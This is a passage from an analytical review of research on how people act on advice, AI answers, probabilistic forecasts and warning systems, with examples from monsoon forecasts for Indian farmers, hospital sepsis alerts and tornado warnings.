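Less able participants also tended to know less about their own accuracy, so the people with the most to gain from the AI often used it badly. The gap in predicted accuracy between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 with it. Caplin and colleagues estimate that perfect self-knowledge would reduce the gap to 2.3, but they did not train anyone to test this. People who know their own accuracy may also differ from others in ways that help them use AI, although the result held after the researchers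 accounted for scores on a reasoning test.

Using AI can change people's confidence in their own ability. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and let them choose whether to see advice from ChatGPT. People asked for the advice more often when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received the advice, and receiving it raised confidence in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. If confidence rises this way whether or not the advice is sound, people may become worse at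 judging when to override it.

### Ranges that make advice more persuasive

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, people agreed less with a medical search engine when its answers included first-person hedges, which gives some support to the worry that admitting uncertainty makes people ignore a forecast. Numerical ranges seem to work differently. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) tested such ranges in 12 studies, mostly about sport, with 17,615 participants. In a typical study, American football fans predicted the total points in upcoming games and then saw a statistical model's prediction. Some saw only its best guess of 45 points. Others also saw that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their bonus.

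In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with a range, though not every difference was statistically significant. The pattern held for both human advisers and models, for 75% and 95% ranges, and for participants who could adjust their estimates instead of choosing one. Two studies covered topics other than sport, namely deaths from COVID-19 and the preferences of other survey respondents.

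Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons. An adviser who claims to know exactly how many points two teams will score is hard to believe, so giving a range may make the adviser more credible. A range also lets people check their own guesses. A fan who predicted 70 points can't tell from a best guess of 45 whether a 25-point difference is unusual. With a range, he can see that a total of 70 is unlikely according to the model, and if the model is calibrated, he has good reason to reconsider. A hedge such as "I'm not sure" doesn't give him that information, which might explain why it had the opposite effect, although the two sets of experiments also differed in many other ways.

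Giving a range made people more willing to follow advice, regardless of the advice's quality or whether they knew the adviser's record. A range can therefore lead people to rely too much on a poor model as easily as it can help them make better use of a good one. Gaertig and Simmons took their ranges from past data, betting odds and published models, so participants who trusted them were usually right to do so. People might give the same trust to an AI that invents narrow ranges, even though those ranges have no such basis.

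### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

Many experiments force people to answer, but in practice people can often decline. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether having AI available affects that choice. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in six films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants could see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

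Participants chose whether to see the AI's answer in the first four experiments, but it appeared automatically in the fifth, which the paper calls Study 4. Studies 2 to 4 compared people who had no money at stake with people who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
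|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost never declined to answer. When no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell by about two thirds. Replacing "I don't know" with wrong AI answers would not have lowered that share, so the AI must also have led people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. Yet in Study 2, the only one to measure confidence, people with AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake, compared with 30 for people working alone.

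Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only if a person thinks their answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The rates in Study 3 imply that people working alone lost about half a cent per question, while people with AI lost about 6 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues expected money to make people decline more often, but less so when AI was available. They did not find that difference in any of the three studies. Money had little effect on declining in Study 2, where the researchers mentioned the stakes only at the start. In Study 3, where they repeated the stakes before every question, money raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it.

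Money also made people less dependent on the AI. In Study 3, they asked for its answer on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more right. In Study 4, they could not avoid seeing the AI's answer, but the share of correct answers rose from 7% to 14%, so they must have rejected the AI's answer more often. The researchers did not record whether participants searched for the answer elsewhere.

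Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the results because the AI was almost always wrong, but this inference is too strong. A participant who believed that the AI was usually right about films had good reason to answer, even with money at stake, and everyday experience with chatbots could have encouraged that belief. Calling the decision a mistake because the AI was wrong repeats the error that Guo and colleagues criticised. The experiments do show that people failed to notice that the AI was unreliable on these questions, and that a small payment made them somewhat more careful.

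It is also unclear how far the result extends. All five experiments used the same six questions, which the researchers chose because the model failed on them. More advanced models, including GPT-5.5, often answered five of the six correctly. Nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the AI is usually right, or what they would do with more than 10 cents at stake. People might also behave differently if the AI itself declined to answer.

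Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way toward another person's advice. The order of events may explain part of the difference. People in judge-advisor experiments commit to an answer before they see the advice, so they have a position to defend, while people in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments could see the AI's answer before giving their own.

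### What the AI label changes

People may respond to the words "AI forecast" before they have seen how well the AI performs. In August 2026, the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, published a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults. Its article *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports that about 80% said they would be confident making decisions with forecasts from today's physics-based models, compared with about 40% for AI forecasts that they might receive in future. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* reports that 30% were "very confident" in the existing method and 11% in AI.

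Some of this gap reflects unfamiliarity more than distrust. About 78% of respondents rated physics-based forecasts as accurate, and 45% said the same of AI forecasts. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that about a fifth did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with fewer than 1% for physics-based forecasts. Among people who gave an opinion, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate, which narrows the gap from 33 points to a little over 20. Edward Pope, who led the research, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism", since AI forecasts are not yet routinely available and people have had little chance to judge them.

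The survey measured what people say they would do with a forecast they have not received. The Met Office's surveys about its existing warnings come closer to measuring behaviour because they ask people what they did. After a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, 96% of people surveyed in the area said they had known about it, and 97% of those reported taking action. No comparable figures exist for AI forecasts, so nobody knows whether people who say they lack confidence in AI would ignore a similar warning from an AI system.

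An experiment with investors came closer to measuring behaviour by changing only the stated source of a forecast. In August 2024, researchers asked 1,800 American investors what return they expected from the S&P 500 share index over the next year. The average answer was 8.3%. The investors then saw a forecast of 5% and could revise their answers, with €50 prizes for the five most accurate people. Some read that the forecast came from Goldman Sachs analysts, some that those analysts had used advanced AI tools, and others that an AI model had produced it alone.

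On average, investors moved about halfway toward the forecast, so someone who had expected 8.3% would end up near 6.6%. They moved significantly less when the analysts had used AI, and this drop was clearer than the one for the forecast from AI alone, even though they rated that forecast the least credible. In follow-up experiments, mentioning AI lowered credibility ratings by about 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. These effects look small beside the gap in the Met Office survey, although that survey was about weather rather than share prices and used different measures.

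How much people said they trusted the AI also poorly predicted who would follow it. Women rated AI as slightly less trustworthy than Goldman Sachs (3.8 on a scale where 4 is neutral), but they moved further toward the AI's forecast than men did. In another experiment with 600 investors, people moved further toward an AI forecast when they read that the AI used ordinary least squares regression, a standard statistical method. Mentioning deep learning had no such effect, even though deep learning usually predicts returns better than regression. All these results are about expectations, since the investors did not buy or sell shares.

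## How farmers acted on probabilistic monsoon forecasts

The investors could revise their expectations without risking any money, but a farmer who acts on a forecast buys seed, hires labour and commits land months before the harvest. In much of India, the right time to do so depends on when the monsoon brings continuous rain to the farmer's area.

A farmer who sows just after continuous rain begins gets a longer growing season and usually a higher yield. If she sows after an early burst of rain that gives way to a dry spell (a false start), the seeds may not germinate and she may lose the money she spent on them, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *The value of forecasts*, estimate from 25 years of Indian data that when continuous rain arrives a week and a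 half late, rice yields fall by 1 to 1.7% and cotton yields by 2.6 to 4.3%, even if the season's total rainfall is the same.

The best-known public forecast, from the India Meteorological Department, predicts about two weeks ahead when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at India's southern tip. That date has almost no correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere in the country, so the forecast is little help in predicting the local date there.

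### A trial in 250 villages

In 2022, Burlig and colleagues ran a randomized trial in the state of Telangana. They offered farmers a forecast in 100 villages and insurance against a late monsoon in 50, and used another 100 villages as a control group. The forecast came from a Potsdam Institute statistical model that searches climate data from the months before the monsoon for tipping points. This model is not one of the AI weather models that India used in 2025, so the trial shows how farmers respond to a good forecast in general.

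Interviewers told farmers that the forecast had been within a week of the monsoon's true start in 37 of the past 50 years, and in all of the last ten. They then said the rains would probably start between 11 and 19 June, pause from 20 to 29 June and become continuous after that. Farmers received a range of dates and a track record of 74%, but no probability for each week. The ten-year streak may have made the forecast sound more certain than the longer record justified. A method that is right 74% of the time has only about a 5% chance of being right ten times in a row.

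To measure farmers' beliefs about when the monsoon would start, the interviewers gave each farmer ten beans to distribute among *kartes*, local calendar periods of about two weeks. Farmers first placed one bean for each of the last ten monsoons, according to *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same trial. They then said whether they expected this year's monsoon to be early, on time or late, and moved the beans to match. Three beans on one karte meant a 30% chance that the monsoon would start then. The interviewers repeated the exercise about two weeks after giving the forecast.

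Some farmers initially expected the monsoon as much as four weeks earlier than others, and much of this disagreement was within villages. In the second round, the average farmer in the control villages expected a date about ten days from the forecast, compared with about seven days in the forecast villages. Farmers who received the forecast thus moved toward it but still gave some weight to their own expectations, as people with their own evidence should. The monsoon then arrived as forecast.

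The forecast was for an average monsoon, so it was bad news for the third of farmers who had expected the rains earliest and good news for the third who had expected them latest. The table compares each third with control farmers who had similar expectations. Percentages are relative to the average for the whole control group.

| Effect of the forecast | Bad news (expected early rain) | No news (expected average timing) | Good news (expected late rain) |
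|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Chance of growing a cash crop | +1.5 points | +4.5 points | +17 points |
| Spending on seed, labour and other inputs | −9% | −4% | +31% |
| Crop output | −25% | −16% | +22% |

The clearest results are the cut in land after bad news and the increases in cash crops and spending after good news. The increase in land after good news narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the drop in spending after bad news could easily be due to chance. Burlig and colleagues had planned to compare two groups, but about 40% of farmers already expected the monsoon within the forecast dates, so they divided the farmers into thirds instead. An analysis that used each farmer's expected date directly gave similar results.

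The response to good news looks large given how little beliefs moved. Among farmers who received no forecast, those who expected the monsoon late (75th percentile) scored 0.14 standard deviations lower on an index of farm investment than those who expected it early (25th percentile). Good news raised the same index by 0.31 standard deviations. Perhaps the forecast also made farmers more certain of the date, and so safer committing money. Having farmers spread ten beans over two-week periods is also a crude way to measure beliefs, and may have hidden part of the change.

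Farmers in the insurance villages were offered protection against a late monsoon but no forecast. The policy paid up to about $190 if the monsoon was at least 30 days late, and less for shorter delays. The offer had no measurable effect on farmers' beliefs about the monsoon, but those who received it spent about 18% more on inputs. Most of the extra investment came from farmers who had expected early or average rain. Farmers with the same expectations who heard the forecast farmed less land.

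### Building in what farmers already know

A farmer still waiting for the monsoon in late June knows that it has not started yet, but an average of past years does not take this into account. Aitken and colleagues built this information into the system that India used in 2025. In one region, historical records alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon starts in the week after 26 June. If it has not started by 26 June, the chance is 42%. The chance is higher because it counts only the years in which the monsoon started after that date, which the two figures imply are about 21.4% of all years. Aitken and colleagues call the model that updates the chances in this way an *evolving-expectations* model.

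The choice of baseline determines whether a forecast looks helpful. Suppose the true chance is 42% and a weak model gives 25%. Compared with the 9% baseline, the forecast looks helpful because it is closer to the true chance. But a farmer who already expected 42% and believed the forecast would become less prepared for rain. Aitken and colleagues therefore argue that forecasters should send out a forecast only if it beats the evolving-expectations model. The AI models alone did not meet that standard more than a week ahead.

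One reason is overconfidence, which is not limited to NGCM. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) compared several weather models in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* and found that most of the models' forecasts gave the start of the monsoon a higher probability than past seasons justified. Runs of the same model can share errors, so treating their agreement as independent confirmation is a form of correlation neglect.

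False starts also make the monsoon's start hard to forecast, because a model can correctly predict five wet days without being able to predict whether the rain will last. Aitken and colleagues count a wet spell as the start of the monsoon only if no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. To predict a start 15 days ahead, a model would have to forecast rain over the next 45 days, which current AI models can't do skillfully.

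The blended system combines the evolving-expectations probabilities with rainfall forecasts from two AI models, Google's NGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS. A statistical model uses past seasons to estimate how often the monsoon began after each combination of signals, and gives the probability that it will begin in each of the next four weeks. The model gives a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when rain usually lasts, and less when rain often stops again. It also adjusts for overlap between the signals to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

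In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the blend's Brier score for the week ahead was about 15% better than the evolving-expectations model's and about 25% better than the historical average's. A good part of the apparent gain over the historical average therefore came from information that farmers already had. The blend's advantage over both baselines was smaller for forecasts further ahead but lasted for all four weeks.

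### Judging a forecast by changed decisions

Aitken and colleagues propose judging forecasts by the decisions they change. In support, they prove that the number of farmers who change a decision because of a forecast is, on average, no higher than the number who can expect to benefit from receiving such forecasts. This is because a farmer changes her plan only if another one now looks better to her, and if the probabilities are right, the new plan is better on average.

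The Telangana trial shows why farm profit alone can be a misleading measure of a forecast's value. Floods in July, which the forecast did not cover, hit more than half of the farmers, and those who had planted more valuable crops after good news lost more. Farmers who received bad news earned about $400 less from farming than similar control farmers, though this estimate is imprecise. Those who received good news spent about $440 more on inputs and earned no more. Among farmers who escaped the floods, profits moved in the same direction as investment, but Burlig and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and none of its estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero.

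Farm profit also doesn't capture what people do with the money they don't put into their fields. Farmers who received bad news seem to have turned to other businesses, although that estimate is also imprecise. Across all the forecast villages, food consumption per person was 7% higher than in the control villages. This is more direct evidence that the forecast helped than the changed decisions are, because it measures something farmers gained.

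Changes in farmers' decisions can't show whether the forecast was accurate. In tests on the years 1965 to 2015, the Potsdam model was wrong 27% of the time. If it had been wrong in 2022, farmers who had correctly expected a late monsoon might still have cultivated 21% more land and spent 31% more because of the forecast. Only a record of many past forecasts can show whether the probabilities are right, and Aitken and colleagues tested the blend on decades of past monsoons. The proof also requires that a forecast include everything farmers assume it includes, which is harder to check because no forecaster knows everything a farmer knows about her own land.

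Reporting only the average change in farmers' decisions can also make a useful forecast look useless. In Telangana, the three groups' changes in cultivated land average about −2%, because increases after good news cancel most of the cuts after bad news. Burlig and colleagues found the effect because they had asked farmers what they expected before giving them the forecast.

Innovation Commission counts six rigorous randomized trials of weather forecasts for farmers, five of which found changes in behaviour. In the sixth, by Fafchamps and Minten (2012) in the Indian state of Maharashtra, text messages with weather and market information changed nothing that the researchers measured. Farmers there received up to a hundred messages a month, including prices and crop advice, and Innovation Commission suggests that the forecasts got lost among them. Farmers may also have responded to the forecasts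 in opposite ways, so that the effects cancelled out. Innovation Commission has an interest in the question because its staff work at a University of Chicago laboratory that helped to run India's 2025 programme.

Farmers are sometimes right to ignore a forecast, because it may not be accurate where they live. Burlig and colleagues note that India's national forecast of total monsoon rain has no correlation with actual rainfall in much of the country. Innovation Commission cites non-experimental work in which Rosenzweig and Udry (2019) found that farmers invest more after a favourable seasonal forecast in the parts of India where such forecasts are more accurate.

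### Messages to 38 million farmers

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent the blended forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, which led many people to expect early rain everywhere. Five days later, its northward advance stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted this pause, so they could have stopped farmers from sowing too soon in response to the early arrival in Kerala.

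Some messages came too late to help. Aitken and colleagues report that in seven of the 28 forecast areas, the rains had started, by the researchers' definition, before the first message went out. The ministry's programme kept sending messages because it used the weather department's official declaration, which follows different criteria, to decide when to stop.

Afterwards, interviewers from the government's farmer call centres phoned recipients in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. New Kerala's *How AI is Transforming Indian Farms* reports that a minister told parliament that 31 to 52% of farmers had adjusted their planting decisions. According to Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025), they mainly changed how they prepared their land, when they sowed, and which crops and inputs they chose. The government's Press Information Bureau has since repeated the figure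 as a result of the programme.

The survey had no control group, so it can't show how many of these farmers would have changed their plans anyway. In Telangana, 57% of control farmers, who got no forecast from the researchers, grew a different mix of crops from the year before. That figure isn't directly comparable, because the call centres asked about changes made in response to the messages, but it shows how common change is from one season to the next. The monsoon's unusual stall would have forced many farmers to change their plans in any case, and some may have credited the forecast with changes they made because of the weather they saw. Farmers may also have wanted to please a government interviewer who was asking about a government service.

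An earlier pilot offers even weaker evidence that forecasts changed what farmers did. In 2024, Precision Development (PxD), the non-profit that designed the messages, helped to send forecasts to more than 9 million farmers. PxD reports that 90% of a sample of 339 found the information useful for planting, but people can say this without doing anything differently.

The economist Michael Kremer, who co-directs the initiative behind the forecasts, made a larger claim in an announcement by the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth. He said the forecasts probably earned farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spent. Innovation Commission puts the total cost at about 2.7 cents per farmer, so the claim requires an average gain of about $2.70. Four randomized trials found larger gains, of $5 to $141 per farmer, but some of them also gave farmers price information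 or farming advice. Kremer spoke before the call centres had surveyed anyone.

The same announcement describes Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh who switched to more profitable crops because the forecast convinced him that the season would be long enough. The Telangana farmers who received good news responded similarly. But if millions of farmers made the same switch, the price of those crops could fall. Aitken and colleagues' proof assumes that one farmer's decision does not affect another's payoff, which is more plausible for a few hundred villages than for 38 million people.

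PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India–Kharif 2025* describes a randomized comparison in the state of Odisha that avoids some of the survey's problems. PxD randomly assigned 57 administrative blocks to receive the forecasts by both recorded voice call and text, and 61 blocks to receive only texts. Interviewers then asked 1,007 farmers in the first group and 1,051 in the second whether they remembered and understood the messages, what they planted and how their crops did.

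This design can measure the effect of adding calls, but not the effect of the forecast itself, because both groups received the forecast. Suppose 45% of farmers who got calls changed their plans, compared with 40% of those who got only texts. The calls would have changed the plans of about 5% of farmers, but the texts might account for all of the other 40% or none of it. If the two groups did not differ, the texts might have been enough, or neither kind of message might have worked. To measure the effect of the forecast, some blocks would have to receive no message, as the control villages did in Telangana.

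Outsiders can at least check the forecasts, because Aitken and colleagues publicly archived the 2025 probabilities as they produced them, so they could not adjust them afterwards. They planned to do the same in 2026. But each season adds only one monsoon to the record, and neighbouring areas share much of the same weather, so it will take many years to confirm that the live forecasts are well calibrated.

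## How false alarms change the response to warnings

The farmers in India received probabilities every week, whether they were high or low. A warning system, by contrast, issues a warning only when its estimate of a risk passes a set level. When the event is rare, most of its warnings are false alarms, even if the system is good at detecting it.

### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

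Suppose that 2% of patients deteriorate, and that an AI system issues warnings for 80% of those who do and 5% of those who do not. Out of 10,000 patients, 200 deteriorate, and the system issues warnings for 160 of them. It also issues warnings for 490 of the 9,800 who stay well. Only 160 of its 650 warnings are correct, or about 25%. This share is the *positive predictive value* (PPV). The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of patients without a warning who stay well, here 9,310 of 9,350, or 99.6%.

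The PPV depends on the base rate as well as the detector. This system flags 80% of patients who deteriorate and 5% of those who don't, so a warning multiplies the odds of deterioration by 16. On a ward where 20% of patients deteriorate, 80% of the same system's warnings would be right.

Moving the alert level to reduce false alarms increases misses. The table shows three alert levels for the same detector and the same 10,000 patients, assuming that the risk scores of both groups follow bell curves with equal spread.

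| Alert level | Events caught | Events missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 113 | 87 | 98 | 54% |
| Middle | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% |
| Low | 190 | 10 | 1,960 | 9% |

Going from the middle level to the low one catches 30 more events and adds 1,470 false alarms. Only 2% of the extra warnings are correct, so the change is worthwhile only if each response costs less than 2% of the loss it would prevent in a real event. Designers often choose a low level anyway. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) attributes the many false alarms in safety-related workplaces to a "fail-safe approach" meant to miss as few critical events as possible.

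Published models for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, vary widely in their trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026) describes one that caught 26% of cases and wrongly flagged 2% of the other patients, and another that caught 90% and wrongly flagged 36%. The models also differed in design, so the alert level does not explain the whole difference.

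### Acting on the alarm and relaxing when it is silent

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance*, which has a narrower meaning here than in research on AI advice, is continuing other work while the alarm is silent. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance should depend only on the PPV (the share of alarms that are correct) and reliance only on the NPV (the share of silences that are correct). False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. In several experiments, however, false alarms reduced both.

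In one of the founding experiments, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred on 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one. A fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both flawed alarms were right on 60% of trials.

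| Alarm | Response time when a true alarm sounded | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

People with the false-alarm-prone system still responded to 93% of true alarms, but they seem to have checked the gauge first. Checking was sensible because only 40 of their 72 alarms were true. Yet they took longer than people who had no alarm, and they accepted about a third of the false alarms.

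Their behaviour while the alarm was silent is harder to justify. This alarm never missed a failure, and the researchers had told participants which kind of error to expect, so participants could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even during the silences, their joystick control was worse than that of people with the perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole system. They also suggest the sound itself may have been disruptive, since this group heard 72 alarms and the group with the miss-prone system heard eight.

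Wiczorek and colleagues tested the first explanation by making both kinds of error equally visible. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", and learned after each image whether they had been right. In two of the groups, 90% of green cues were correct. The group whose red cues were correct 95% of the time relied on the green cues, but the group whose red cues were correct 75% of the time gave the green cues no weight. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no such effect on responses to the red cues. Noticeability alone therefore doesn't explain why false alarms reduce reliance. All four groups would have done better by copying the cues than they did by combining them with their own judgement.

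Other evidence suggests that people can separate their compliance with alarms from their reliance on silence. In a meta-analysis in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found that a 10-point rise in the share of alarms that were correct (PPV) was associated with about 7 points more compliance without checking. A 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct (NPV) was associated with about 9 points more reliance without checking. In Schuler's own experiments, participants adjusted to alarms and silences separately. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), an experiment on air-traffic alerts, found that misses harmed performance more than false alarms did. Dixon's alarm sounded on 80% of the trials without a failure, so the damage to reliance may partly reflect an unusually bad system.

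### Matching the alarm's record

People often respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

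Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor policy for someone who cannot tell which ones are true. Suppose responding costs $100 and prevents a loss of $500, and 25% of alarms are true. The average cost per alarm is $100 if the user responds to every alarm and $125 if the user ignores them all. Responding to a random quarter costs about $119 per alarm and misses three quarters of the real events. Responding to only some alarms makes sense when the user has other evidence about which ones to believe.

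Researchers have also tried to estimate the reliability below which people do better without an aid. Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated this threshold at about 70%. In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues re-estimated it from 12 studies at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Later experiments roughly fit these estimates. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved people's performance, but one with 60% reliability did not. False alarms may also matter apart from overall reliability. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), sound cues that were right 80% of the time helped people spot road hazards when the only errors were misses, but people ignored the cues when the errors included false alarms.

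An accuracy threshold such as 65% is a bad guide to warnings about rare events, because accuracy includes every case in which a system correctly gives no warning. The hospital system with the middle alert level is correct for 95% of patients even though three quarters of its warnings are false. A system that never warned anyone would be correct for 98%. Rein and colleagues had this problem when assessing a tool that warns air-traffic controllers of possible collisions. The tool passed the 65% threshold when they counted all the cases in which it correctly gave no warning, and failed when they counted none of them. They could not find a better threshold based on positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that are correct.

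### Prescribing alerts in hospitals

Hospital software has long warned doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses, usually with fixed rules rather than AI. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) write in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that numerous studies report doctors often override these alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) examined two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95% of the 4.4 million alerts the software produced. These included more than three alerts for every drug ordered for an inpatient.

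The usual explanation for ignored alerts is *alarm fatigue*, in which people who face many unimportant alarms stop responding properly to important ones. But medical staff may also override useless alerts because they are useless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) checked 382 alerts against patients' records and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant, so dismissing every alert would have been right about 93% of the time. The study selected 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general may be more useful than these.

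Other overrides put patients at risk. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in American primary care. Clinicians overrode 60% of them, even though the software's operators had screened the alerts to remove unimportant ones. Reviewers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or heart damage. At the Saudi hospitals, the overrides that reviewers most often judged wrong involved drug allergies. Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, because staff who get used to dismissing trivial alerts also dismiss serious ones. However, these studies did not vary the number of alerts, so the mistakes could have other causes.

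### AI alerts for sepsis and deterioration

Sepsis seems well suited to AI warnings because early treatment matters and the first signs are easy to miss. Epic, a large American medical-records software company, sold hospitals an early model for detecting it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that the model caught only 33% of cases in an independent evaluation published in 2021, with a PPV of 12%. Staff who responded to every warning would have dealt with about seven false alarms for each case it caught.

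A system called TREWS looked better in a 2022 study. It monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals and flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they received antibiotics. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians responded to the alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) points out that an observational study cannot show that the alert caused the difference. Staff on an overstretched ward, for example, might both respond late and give worse care.

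Randomized trials avoid this problem, but few exist. The first two below come from *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), and the third from *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024).

| Trial | Outcome | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, 598 patients; the system also notified a pharmacist | Median time to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
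| | Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 |
| Thai hospital, 574 patients | Antibiotics within one hour | 60.1% | 68.4% |
| | Median time to antibiotics | 50 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Intensive care unit, InSight model | Mean hospital stay | 13.0 days | 10.3 days |
| | Deaths in hospital | 21.3% | 9.0% |

The trials suggest that alerts can speed up treatment, though the four-minute gain in Thailand is small. In the first trial, the pharmacist may have contributed as much to the result as the alert sent to doctors. A drop in deaths of more than half would be surprisingly large for an alert, and the InSight trial took place in a single unit, with mortality as a secondary outcome.

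The results of the first two trials also cover only patients who had sepsis, so they show the benefits of true alarms but not the staff time and unnecessary antibiotics that result from false ones. The Japanese guidelines raise the same concern about unnecessary antibiotics. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, argues that hospitals should judge alerts by whether they safely change care and by how many alerts staff have to deal with, instead of by AUC. Kshatri cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies in which sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. Few studies of machine-learning alerts measure the results of using them in practice. Only three of the 11 in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) did so.

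Studies of patient outcomes may not measure how staff respond to warnings. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) examined Korean hospitals that introduced an AI warning system on their general wards at different times. Among patients who triggered an alert, critical care and stronger antibiotics came sooner with the system in place than before, but both differences could be due to chance. The researchers did not measure whether staff acknowledged or followed the alerts, so it is unclear how much the warnings contributed to any improvement.

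### Tornado warnings and sirens

About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so their PPV is about the same as that of the hospital system at its middle level. It is less clear that these false alarms make people ignore the warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they would take shelter or other protective action. Respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their beliefs about the share of false alarms did not correlate with the true local figure. Those who believed the share was higher were, if anything, more likely to act.

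Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied records of tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and reached a different conclusion. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent local warnings had been false. Casualties are a more important measure than survey answers, but the false alarms may not have caused the additional casualties. Places where forecasters struggle to identify tornadoes could have both more false alarms and less useful warnings. Residents might also react to false alarms without being able to estimate how common they are, which would reconcile the two results.

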